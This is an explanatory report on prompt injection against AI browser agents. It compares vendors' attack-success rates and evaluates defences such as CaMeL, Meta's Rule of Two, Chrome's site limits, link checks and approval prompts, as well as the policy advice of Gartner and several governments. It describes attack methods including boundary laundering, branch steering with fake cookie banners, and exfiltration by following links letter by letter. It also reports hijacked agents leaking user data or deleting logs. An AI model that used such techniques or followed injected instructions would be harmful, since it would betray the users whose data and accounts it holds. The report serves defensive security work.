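In November 2025, Anthropic tested its models with an automated attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 8.0% of them without safeguards. The safeguards from the extension's original launch reduced this only to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about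 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

The July 2026 system card for Opus 5 describes a third test, with 129 simulated environments that were not used in the models' training. Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, and Anthropic selected environments in which the hostile content always reached the agent, in a screenshot or the page's text. The attacker had 10 attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether the attack had achieved its goal. Anthropic ran the models in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, first without safeguards and then in auto mode. The table gives results for models that wrote out their reasoning before acting, which Anthropic calls thinking.

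| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios breached, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The zero that The Decoder reported for Opus 5 therefore measures the model and its filters together. Without the filters, attackers breached 11 scenarios. Claude Cowork always runs the input filter, but it runs the action classifier only in auto mode. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

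Only comparisons within the same test show progress. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8's rate was about four times that of the earlier Opus 4.5, most likely because the newer test used stronger attacks and made sure the model saw them. In the July test, Opus 5's rate without safeguards was almost nine-tenths lower than Opus 4.8's, and the filters reduced the rate further for both models.

For Opus 4.8, about 406 of 1,290 attempts succeeded without safeguards and one succeeded in auto mode. If the two filters were equally good and failed independently, each needed to stop only about 95% of the attacks that succeeded against the model. The card doesn't report how each filter performed alone in the browser. In other settings, the input filter alone stopped about 70% to 76% of the attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.8 in coding, and 28% to 40% in controlling a computer's screen. If it did no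 better in the browser, the action filter must have stopped nearly all of the rest.

Agents that control a computer through its screen have been harder to protect. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, at least one attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By July, the rate per attempt had fallen to 0.54% for Opus 5 in thinking mode, or 0.25% with the input filter. But one of the 14 test scenarios still failed in every configuration, so even when the average is low, there can be situations in which a patient attacker will almost certainly get through.

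### Are newer models more robust?

The results for Mythos 5 give reason to doubt that better models will solve the problem. Anthropic reported at the model's release that it had the best score yet on a prompt injection test by an outside security company, Gray Swan. But in the browser test without filters, it was almost as easy to hijack as the older Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 did far better in the browser test, but on Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5.

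Thinking had a similarly uneven effect on Opus 4.8. It raised the attack success rate from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser but lowered it from 17.44% to 7.03% when the model was writing code. So resistance seems to depend on the setting and on what a developer has trained for, rather than simply growing with general ability.

Developers can reply that auto mode stopped every attack on Mythos 5. That is a good answer for people who use the finished product, if the result holds outside the test. It is less reassuring for a company that builds its own agent on the bare model, which would have to supply filters of similar quality. A fault in the filters could also expose a weakness in the model that the test result did not show.

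### What the other developers report

OpenAI's recent figures also show a steep fall in attack success rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol and, for the other two models in the family, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These attacks could arrive in emails, web pages, files or the output of tools. Only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks worked on Sol.

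OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported that attackers' success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, but it used a different selection of Gray Swan's attacks, so the two companies' figures can't be used to rank their models against each other.

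OpenAI's cheaper models are less resistant to attack. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a failure rate of 2.87%, almost 14 times Astra's. Here too, results depend on the test. Luna had the lowest attack rate of the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's tests, but the highest in Anthropic's run of Gray Swan's attacks, where attackers beat it within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time.

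The Astra card's prompt-injection results combine different kinds of agent work and give no separate rate for browsing, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 129 scenarios. The closest equivalent in the card is a test in which an agent with a browsing task could open a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

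Chen and colleagues report figures for Google's models but not for its agent in Chrome. Injections from BrowseSafe++, replayed without changes, succeeded on 2.93% of tasks against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.00% against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Perplexity's published numbers for BrowseSafe-Guard measure how often the detector catches injections and raises false alarms, not how often attacks succeed against Comet as a whole.

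Microsoft uses similar layers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It strengthens the model's standing instructions, sets untrusted text apart with a technique called spotlighting, and runs a detector called Prompt Shields. This list can't be compared with Anthropic's browser results because it doesn't include how often attacks get past all the layers together, which a user would need to know when deciding whether to trust an agent in Edge.

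## The view that limits on the agent must carry the security

When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.8 behind its filters in July 2026, one attack in 1,290 still succeeded. That is a good result, but some researchers and developers care more about the one attack that worked. They assume that someone will eventually fool the model, so they want ordinary software to limit what the agent can do when that happens. They prefer ordinary software because its rules work the same way whatever a web page contains.

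Willison is suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through. OpenAI trusts training more than he does, but its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar position. It reproduces a hostile email, written as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, that worked on ChatGPT half the time in a 2025 test. OpenAI argues that filters usually miss such emails because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will successfully lie to that worker, so the company's software caps the refunds.

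### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination behind the Comet theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He usually recommends removing the last of these, since an assistant that can't see the user's data or read outside content is of little use. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found the combination, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the way data could be sent out. But a user who connects an email tool from one company to a web tool from another can recreate the combination, and neither company can prevent it.

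Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should act only with approval from a person or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's exit because it includes actions such as deleting a file or placing an order. The rule therefore also covers attacks that steal no data, such as the email that made OpenAI's agent resign on its user's behalf.

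In one of Meta's example designs, a research assistant can open any web address and fill in forms, but its browser starts without the user's logins. It can therefore read untrusted content and act externally, but has no access to private data. A travel assistant reads the web and holds the user's personal details, so it must get confirmation for every booking and can open only addresses supplied by trusted sources, not ones it has composed itself. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens a company's internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because anything hostile it read on the web is still in the model's input.

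The rule is easy to apply to a research assistant but hard to apply to an agent that answers email, which has to read strangers' messages, see private ones and send replies. Meta would restrict such an agent to reading messages from trusted senders or writing to trusted recipients, or would require approval of each draft. It concedes that some popular uses won't fit the rule, such as agents that run in the background unsupervised.

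### CaMeL on one task

CaMeL lets an agent keep all three abilities and controls how data moves between them. Edoardo Debenedetti and nine colleagues, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In one example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. Anyone who can edit those notes can try to hijack the assistant.

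A planning model starts by turning the request into a short program. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
name    = reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

1. The planning model writes the whole program before anything opens the notes. It sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it never sees what the tools return.
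2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program line by line and stores the notes under a name without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model, the reader, extracts the document's name and the address. It has no tools. If the notes contain an order to forward the user's mailbox, the reader may well be fooled, but it can only return a piece of text, and the program has no line that forwards a mailbox.
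4. The interpreter attaches labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may see it. Values derived from the notes inherit the notes' labels, so it marks the address as untrusted.
5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a rule. If the address is on the user's list of trusted contacts, the email goes out. If not, the interpreter can block it or ask the user.

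The last two steps fix a flaw in the dual LLM pattern, Willison's 2023 proposal to separate a model that plans from one that reads. In that design, an attacker couldn't add a step to the plan but could replace Bob's address with another, and the assistant would send the right document to the wrong person. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepts the correction and praises CaMeL as the first defence he had seen that offered strong guarantees without relying on more AI.

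The first three steps provide what researchers call control-flow integrity, which means that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which actions the agent might take. Untrusted data can still affect which of the planned branches runs and supply a value such as an address. Controlling those values requires rules that someone has to write and maintain, and the CaMeL paper lists this among the system's limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such rules himself.

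### What CaMeL costs on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the usual test for such defences, contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in four simulated settings: office work, Slack, banking and travel. Researchers combine these into several hundred test runs, each containing an attack. The agent calls tools, such as one for sending email, and doesn't use a screen.

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. Other teams have since rerun it and mostly confirm the security, but at a high price in unfinished tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The rerun used an adapted version of the released code, and its purpose was comparison with a competing defence, which completed 59. *AutoDojo* (2026) has figures for the same models with and without CaMeL, on three of the four settings:

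| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |

CaMeL fails some tasks partly because the planning model has to write code for results it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent that receives a list in an unexpected format can read it and adjust. CaMeL's planner has to know the format beforehand, so researchers add it to each tool's description. CaMeL can't do some other tasks at all, because untrusted content determines the steps. If a user asks an agent to follow the setup instructions on a router maker's website, nobody can write the plan before reading the page.

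The rules on data separately reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. Some evaluations leave those checks off, which makes CaMeL look more useful but leaves it unprotected against the swapped address. A success rate for CaMeL therefore means little unless the evaluation states which rules were running.

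The designers' main answer is that better models will reduce the loss in performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested this in October with five models, on a benchmark in which a lead agent gives professional tasks to four specialist agents. One of the team, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL and now belongs to the company AI Sequrity. Giving every agent its own CaMeL, without policy checks, lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. That is an improvement, but it is still a large loss to ask users to accept if they have never knowingly encountered a prompt injection.

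CaMeL's benefit is harder to see in the same study's results for the best models. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, undefended GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks, and only 1.5% succeeded against undefended Fable 5, so CaMeL had almost nothing left to stop. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's score as immunity, since the benchmark may lack the attacks that would work. For the best models, the case for CaMeL now rests on attacks that AgentDojo doesn't contain. A guarantee ought to be most valuable against those attacks, but a benchmark score can't show that.

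Some newer systems put the limits elsewhere and lose fewer tasks. *Kairos* (2026), which enforces security at the boundary between the agent and the systems it acts on, cut attack success on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%. Its agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as without the defence. On the harder, open-ended benchmark from *AgentDyn* (2026), it completed 51.7% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 53.3% without the defence. Under attack, it completed only 37.1%, compared with 55.5% without the defence. *AgentDyn* found that defences that lost few tasks on AgentDojo lost many more when the work was less predictable, and browsing is closer to that kind of work.

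### Where the labels stop

CaMeL's protection works only within the software that tracks the labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues broke it by connecting three agents, each with its own CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an injection, and the lead agent had its reader summarise them. Neither agent's plan had changed at this point, but the lead agent then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled notifications. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

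The researchers call this boundary laundering. They fixed it by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't see. The fix stopped the few attacks that had succeeded against separately protected agents, but it lowered the task completion rate on the professional benchmark by about another 3 percentage points.

Garby and colleagues found a subtler gap inside a single agent. Suppose a program starts by assuming that a customer is rich and changes that to "not rich" if the balance is low. CaMeL labels the answer as secret only when the change happens. If the balance is high, the answer keeps its public label, and the agent may email it to anyone. Leaks of this kind were already known in the 1970s. In normal use, the planning model writes the program before reading anything hostile, so an attacker has no easy way to request a program with this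 flaw. Still, CaMeL had no proof that its tracking was sound, and its designers had called such a proof important further work. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a system with machine-checked proofs. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

CaMeL seemed a poor fit for computer use because a planner can write "send this email" in advance but can't write "click at this point" without knowing what will be there. The point might hold a login button, a delete button or an advertisement.

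Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, got around this by having the planner write out what to do in each situation it can anticipate. At each stage of the plan, the reader describes the screen, and a fixed check compares the description with something the planner expected, such as a cookie banner, and returns yes or no. The interpreter then follows the branch written for that answer, and the reader supplies the coordinates for any click. A hostile page can influence the check's answer or the coordinates, but it can't add a step to the plan.

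These plans average 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and about five calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consists of fallbacks that don't run. The planner's standing instructions include routines that most tasks need, such as dismissing cookie banners. A small open model called UI-TARS solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts with this guidance, compared with 11 without it.

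The tests used OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. The headline result, that the protected agent kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The protected version solved 31 of them (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five, so the 57% figure applies only if something can pick out the successful attempt. OSWorld has a program that checks the answer, but a home user has no such check, and a failed attempt may already have sent an email.

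The same caution applies to the reported improvement for smaller models. UI-TARS rose from 24.4% to 29.0%, but the protected version had three tries at each task. With one try, it solved 51 of the 339 tasks that a program could check, while the unprotected model solved 60.

Fixed plans also allow an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Almost every web plan includes a step for closing cookie banners, so an advertiser can draw a fake banner inside an ad. The reader reports a cookie banner, the plan directs the agent to click it, and the agent ends up on the attacker's site without departing from the plan. CaMeL's labels help little against this because a click, unlike an email, has no recipient for a rule to check.

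The team tried two extra safeguards. The first compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code. It caught simple image ads but missed ads that carried their own code. The second used another model to confirm the first model's reading of the page. Ads with carefully altered pixels got past this check, even when the researchers made it sensitive enough to raise many false alarms.

Foerster and colleagues reply that steering gives an attacker much less power than hijacking. The attacker can trigger only actions already in the plan, and an attack on something specific, such as a bank transfer, would have to deceive the reader several times in a coordinated way. They also found that OSWorld tasks depended less on live observation than they had expected. Results varied mostly with the planner, so they expect stronger models to close more of the gap. The design uses 1.88 times as many tokens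 as the unprotected agent, which is not prohibitive. It is therefore plausible for routine office work, but it is less useful to someone who wants to send an agent to unfamiliar websites full of advertisements.

### Limits in Chrome

Google's browser agent borrows from these designs but doesn't isolate its planner, which reads web pages while it works. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls the planner "inherently vulnerable" to indirect injection and describes the restrictions Google has placed on it.

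For each task in Chrome, a component that doesn't read web content decides which sites are relevant and sorts them into two sets, one that the agent may only read and one where it may also click and type. If a user asks the agent to put a recipe's ingredients in a supermarket basket, the recipe site belongs in the first set and the supermarket in the second. If a comment under the recipe hijacks the agent, it can't go to the user's bank unless the component accepts the bank as relevant, and it can't type what it has read into any site except the supermarket. Chrome also withholds embedded frames from sites outside the two sets, so the model never receives most advertisements.

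Parker adds that the first version left out part of this design and tracked only the sites where the agent could act. This may be why the University of Washington study found Gemini reading frames from other sites a few weeks later.

In Chrome, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. It sees a description of the action but not the page's text, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly. But the veto still depends on a model's judgement, as do some of the checks that decide which sites are relevant, so Chrome's limits are partly fixed rules and partly filters.

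The restrictions protect users much better in some tasks than in others. They would probably have stopped the Comet theft, because summarising a Reddit thread doesn't require access to Gmail. They offer much less protection when a user asks the agent to answer their email, because the hostile message, the private mail and the send button are all on one site, which the agent needs permission to read and use.

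### Checks on links

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted websites can't fully stop an agent from leaking data through the addresses it opens, because a trusted site may redirect the visitor elsewhere. OpenAI instead checks the exact address against an index of public pages, built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, the agent may open it automatically, since an address that already existed is unlikely to contain this user's data. If it isn't, the agent looks for another source or the user sees a warning. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Embrace The Red, a blog about attacks on AI systems, this has made attacks more complex but hasn't solved the problem.

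Anthropic applied a similar rule to Claude's web-fetching tool, and in July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul found a way around it. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, as well as links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a pretext for the agent to spell out the user's name by following them. He could then read the user's name, home city and employer from the site's logs. The information was in the order of the visits, so no single address contained a secret. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages.

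Lists of permitted sites have also failed in ordinary ways. Claude Cowork could send data only to approved domains, one of which was Anthropic's own service for developers. The security firm PromptArmor got the agent to upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service. These failures are errors in particular rules, which vendors can fix permanently, unlike a model's tendency to follow instructions. But vendors have to anticipate every route out of the system when they write each rule.

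### Logged-out and locked-down modes

A cruder limit is to keep the agent away from the user's accounts. ChatGPT Atlas could run its agent logged out, and ChatGPT's cloud browser starts with no logged-in sessions, much like Meta's research assistant. If a logged-out agent is hijacked, it has little to steal beyond what the user put in the request. But a logged-out agent can't check an order or reply to a message unless the user signs in.

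Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began offering to personal accounts in June 2026, restricts the ways an attacker could get data out. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it limits browsing to stored copies of pages, blocks images from the web and turns off deep research. It also turns off agent mode, so users who want an agent to browse and act for them must leave Lockdown Mode, which they can do for a single chat with a couple of clicks.

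Willison liked Lockdown Mode because its restrictions don't depend on an AI's judgement. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings must not provide robust protection against a determined data thief. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes the mode as unnecessary for most users, and the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended it for people at elevated risk because of who they are or what they work on. That is reasonable if attackers choose their targets, but a hostile comment on a popular page reaches anyone who asks for a summary of it.

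### Confirmation prompts and fatigue

When an agent needs every ability at once, most designs fall back on asking the user. Parker lists three occasions when Chrome does so. The agent needs permission to open sites on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and to sign in with a saved password. Before a purchase, payment or message, it "will try to pause" and either get approval or hand the final step to the user. Recognising that a button on an unfamiliar page sends money is harder than checking a site against a fixed list, and the words "will try" allow for misses.

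People also stop reading the approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that testers in a study of the company's coding agent refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In real use, people approved 97% of requests. That proves little by itself, because most of those requests were probably harmless, but 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

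The figures support Anthropic's decision to replace most approval prompts with an automatic check, so the company had a reason to publish them. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Someone who sees one payment screen per purchase may read it more carefully than a programmer reads a fiftieth command.

Designers of restricted agents knew about fatigue, and the CaMeL paper lists it among the system's limitations. They try to ask users less often and about things people can judge. CaMeL needs to interrupt only when a rule can't settle whether data may go somewhere, so an email to a known contact goes out without a prompt. If the agent writes a plan in advance, the user can also approve it as a whole. Anthropic's data offer some support for this approach, since users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them and only 3% of individual requests.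 Users who rejected a plan may just have wanted the work done differently, but the rejection suggests they had read it.

Anthropic's automatic check is an imperfect filter. Willison agreed that it is better than constant clicking, but the results made him more eager to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### Attacks that stay within the permissions

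An agent asked to pay a bill needs permission to make payments, and an attacker who changes the account number on the invoice can exploit that same permission. *Bounded Agents* (2026) attributes 14 cases, 78% of those it analyses, to this kind of overlap, in which the attack used the same type of action as the user's task. CaMeL would label the account number as untrusted because it came from the invoice. But genuine account numbers also come from invoices, so the user must decide whether to approve any new payee. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that CaMeL's rules are "temporally local". For example, a rule that checks one payment at a time might allow ten small payments that together empty an account.

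Checking an action against a trusted record outside the agent can sometimes show whether it is legitimate. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that help run computer networks, where hostile text in a ticket might falsely state that a manager has approved a change. Banning configuration changes cut unsafe actions from 82.5% to 5%, but also blocked every change that managers really had approved. A second rule looked up each change in the approval system, which the attacker couldn't edit. Under this rule, none of the 240 attacks caused an unsafe action, and all the approved changes went through. Companies often keep such records, but a person buying from a new shop has no equivalent, except perhaps a list of payees at the bank.

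No record would help with a slanted recommendation. If a user asks which tent to buy, CaMeL's plan is to fetch the product pages, have the reader compare them and display the answer. A seller who hides sales instructions in a product page, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, can corrupt the comparison while the plan runs as written. The task requires showing the user text based on those pages, so a rule against showing untrusted text would block the answer.

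The designers don't dispute this. Meta presents its rule as protection against the most serious consequences of injection and explicitly leaves out misinformation in an agent's answer. OpenAI warns that a hostile file can still make ChatGPT answer wrongly in Lockdown Mode. Both companies recommend using limits alongside other defences. Limits can keep the seller from getting the tent buyer's address or card number, but only the model and its filters can keep the seller from manipulating the recommendation.

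## The view that agents should not yet have access to people's accounts

Limits on an agent do little to protect a user who wants it to answer their email, so some people would keep agents out of private accounts until the technology improves. They include analysts at Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, and the two University of Washington researchers who tested seven AI browsers, though the two groups would restrict different things. Government agencies in five countries would allow agents limited access under certain conditions.

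### Gartner's advice to employers

In December 2025 Gartner published a note titled *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. Its authors, Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts, told companies' heads of security to "block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. The advice doesn't cover the browsers people use at home.

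At work, the block would apply whether or not the employee had logged in to anything. Gartner defines an AI browser as one with a sidebar that can summarise the open page and an agent that can complete tasks on websites, including those that require a login. According to Thurrott's *Gartner*, an article on a technology news site, Microsoft Edge already met this definition and Google was adding an agent to Chrome.

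Besides prompt injection, Gartner's analysts worried that an agent might reason badly and book the wrong flights, or give an employee's credentials to a phishing site, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. Employees might also have the agent complete their compulsory security training. Company data could leak even without an attacker, because the browser's AI sidebar often sends open tabs and browsing history to the vendor's servers. Briefly's *Block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future* quotes Gartner's note as recommending that companies tighten the relevant settings centrally.

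The analysts also cited risks "yet to be discovered", as quoted in Briefly's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner*. Undiscovered risks are a weak reason for a ban, since any new technology may have them, but in this case researchers did find new kinds of flaw within months, including the forged clicks that could start tasks in Claude's extension.

Gartner allows an exception if a company assesses the AI service behind a browser and finds its security measures acceptable. The company should then warn employees that anything they view might go to the vendor, so they should close sensitive pages before using the sidebar. Information Security Buzz adds that Gartner wants such companies to have strict policies, continuous monitoring and a very short list of permitted applications.

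Two executives interviewed by TechNewsWorld called the assessment impractical. Will Tran of Spin.AI, a security company, said vendors won't let customers audit a model's training data or internal workings. Akhil Verghese of Krazimo, an AI consultancy, said the terms of service could change after approval. But a company can learn a good deal by planting instructions on its own test pages and watching what the agent does, without looking inside the model. It would have to repeat the test after each major update.

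### The University of Washington warning

Roesner and Kohlbrenner are mainly concerned about logged-in accounts. In the University of Washington's mid-2026 announcement of their research, Kohlbrenner said browser agents "aren't ready for the public". He said even fairly savvy users shouldn't trust an agent to protect their information if its browser holds the credentials for their email or bank.

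Roesner and Kohlbrenner give milder advice on their own website, where they recommend that users "proceed with caution". They warn most strongly against Claude in Chrome, because it can run new code inside web pages, and also consider Atlas, Comet and Chrome with Gemini riskier. They consider Brave, Edge and Firefox more secure but less capable.

An employer following Gartner's advice would block Edge, one of the products the researchers rated as safer. The employer would also block an agent in a separate browser with no logins, even though that setup would avoid most of the danger Kohlbrenner described.

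Roesner and Kohlbrenner base their case on how the products are designed. They worry most about products that rely on the model's training for protection, because attackers and developers are in an arms race. In the university's announcement, Roesner recalled that in the 1990s just visiting a bad website could expose someone to an attack. Browser makers then spent decades making almost any site safe to visit, and she called agents "a big step back". She attributed their rapid release to competitive pressure.

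Whether the risk is too high depends on the user's task. A user has little reason to give an agent access to their bank just to compare prices, whatever the attack rate. But an agent can't sort email without access to the inbox, so the user has to weigh the time saved against the chance of theft, which the Washington study doesn't estimate.

### What government agencies advise

On May 1, 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance announced by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026). The technical director of the UK agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, had written that prompt injection might never be fully stopped. The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, and covers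 agents in general, not just those in browsers.

The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They don't recommend a ban. An extension in an employee's main browser can reach every account the employee is signed in to there, which is hard to reconcile with this advice. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks that have little value.

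In one of their examples, an organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, but reviews those permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access, which allows the attacker to alter contracts and approve payments. Nobody notices for some time because the organisation's records show a trusted agent doing its job.

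To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys and only the permissions its task requires. Credentials should expire when the task is done, and software should check the agent's permission at every request. The agencies also advise following existing security standards, such as the Zero Trust Architecture of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under zero trust, a program has to prove it is authorised even if it is already inside the organisation's network.

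An agent that books an employee's travel could have a separate identity, with its own airline account, mailbox and low-limit payment card. Someone who hijacked the agent could still waste money or read the itinerary, but couldn't open the employee's mailbox. The airline's records would also show which bookings the agent made. If the agent instead worked in the employee's own session, the website might be unable to distinguish the two.

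The agencies want the agent's actions and internal processes logged where the agent can't alter the records. In their example, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies would have a person review any request to delete logs before the agent could carry it out. Logs help mostly after the damage has begun, and the agencies concede that they can be so large and repetitive that the important entries are hard to find.

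Actions that are costly or hard to reverse should require a person's approval, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide in advance which actions those are. The agencies recommend starting with little access and adding more as the organisation learns how the agent behaves.

A company can set up many of these controls for its own systems, but an individual often can't. A bank customer, for instance, usually can't create a second login that can view the balance but not make payments. That customer may have to choose between keeping the agent out of the account and letting it do everything the account allows.

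### The case against a ban

*Securing AI Usage Starts in the Browser*, by Knuth (2026), argues that organisations that block generative AI avoid the risk but lose the value. Employees already use these tools to draft, summarise and automate routine work, and Knuth thinks companies would find it difficult to build their own. He wants employers to allow a tool under conditions, such as only on a fully updated device connected to the company network. Google commissioned the paper and sells software that enforces such conditions. The software may catch an employee uploading confidential files, but checking the device doesn't stop a hostile page from misleading an agent running on it.

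Agents have become much more capable since Gartner's note, so an employer that bans them now gives up more. In December 2025, Thurrott wrote that no AI browser automated tasks well and that many users would therefore give up on them anyway.

A ban may also push employees towards tools their employer can't see. Neon Cyber's *New Research Finds Workforce AI Policy Compliance is an Enforcement Problem* (2026) reports a survey of more than 200 US office workers. Of the 63% who had a clear AI policy and understood it, almost half (about three in ten of everyone surveyed) had knowingly broken it by using unapproved tools.

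Neon Cyber sells software for enforcing such policies. The survey also covered AI tools in general, and pasting a paragraph into a chatbot exposes much less than letting an agent use a logged-in browser. Nor does it show that bans cause unofficial use, which would require a comparison with similar companies that allow the tools. It is better evidence against relying on a written policy than against technical blocks, which stop employees from installing the program. But a block on company computers doesn't cover an employee's own laptop. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security told TechNewsWorld that people try new tools at home first, then bring the habit to work through personal devices and synced browsers.

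Another objection is that blocking browsers targets the wrong thing. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) argues that every threat on Gartner's list comes from the agent and its cloud connection, not the browser around it. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser*, which promotes the company's own browser, says that blocking Comet or Atlas may be easy but restricting Chrome is much harder. In a survey Knuth reports, 88% of IT and security staff said their organisation formally supported Chrome.

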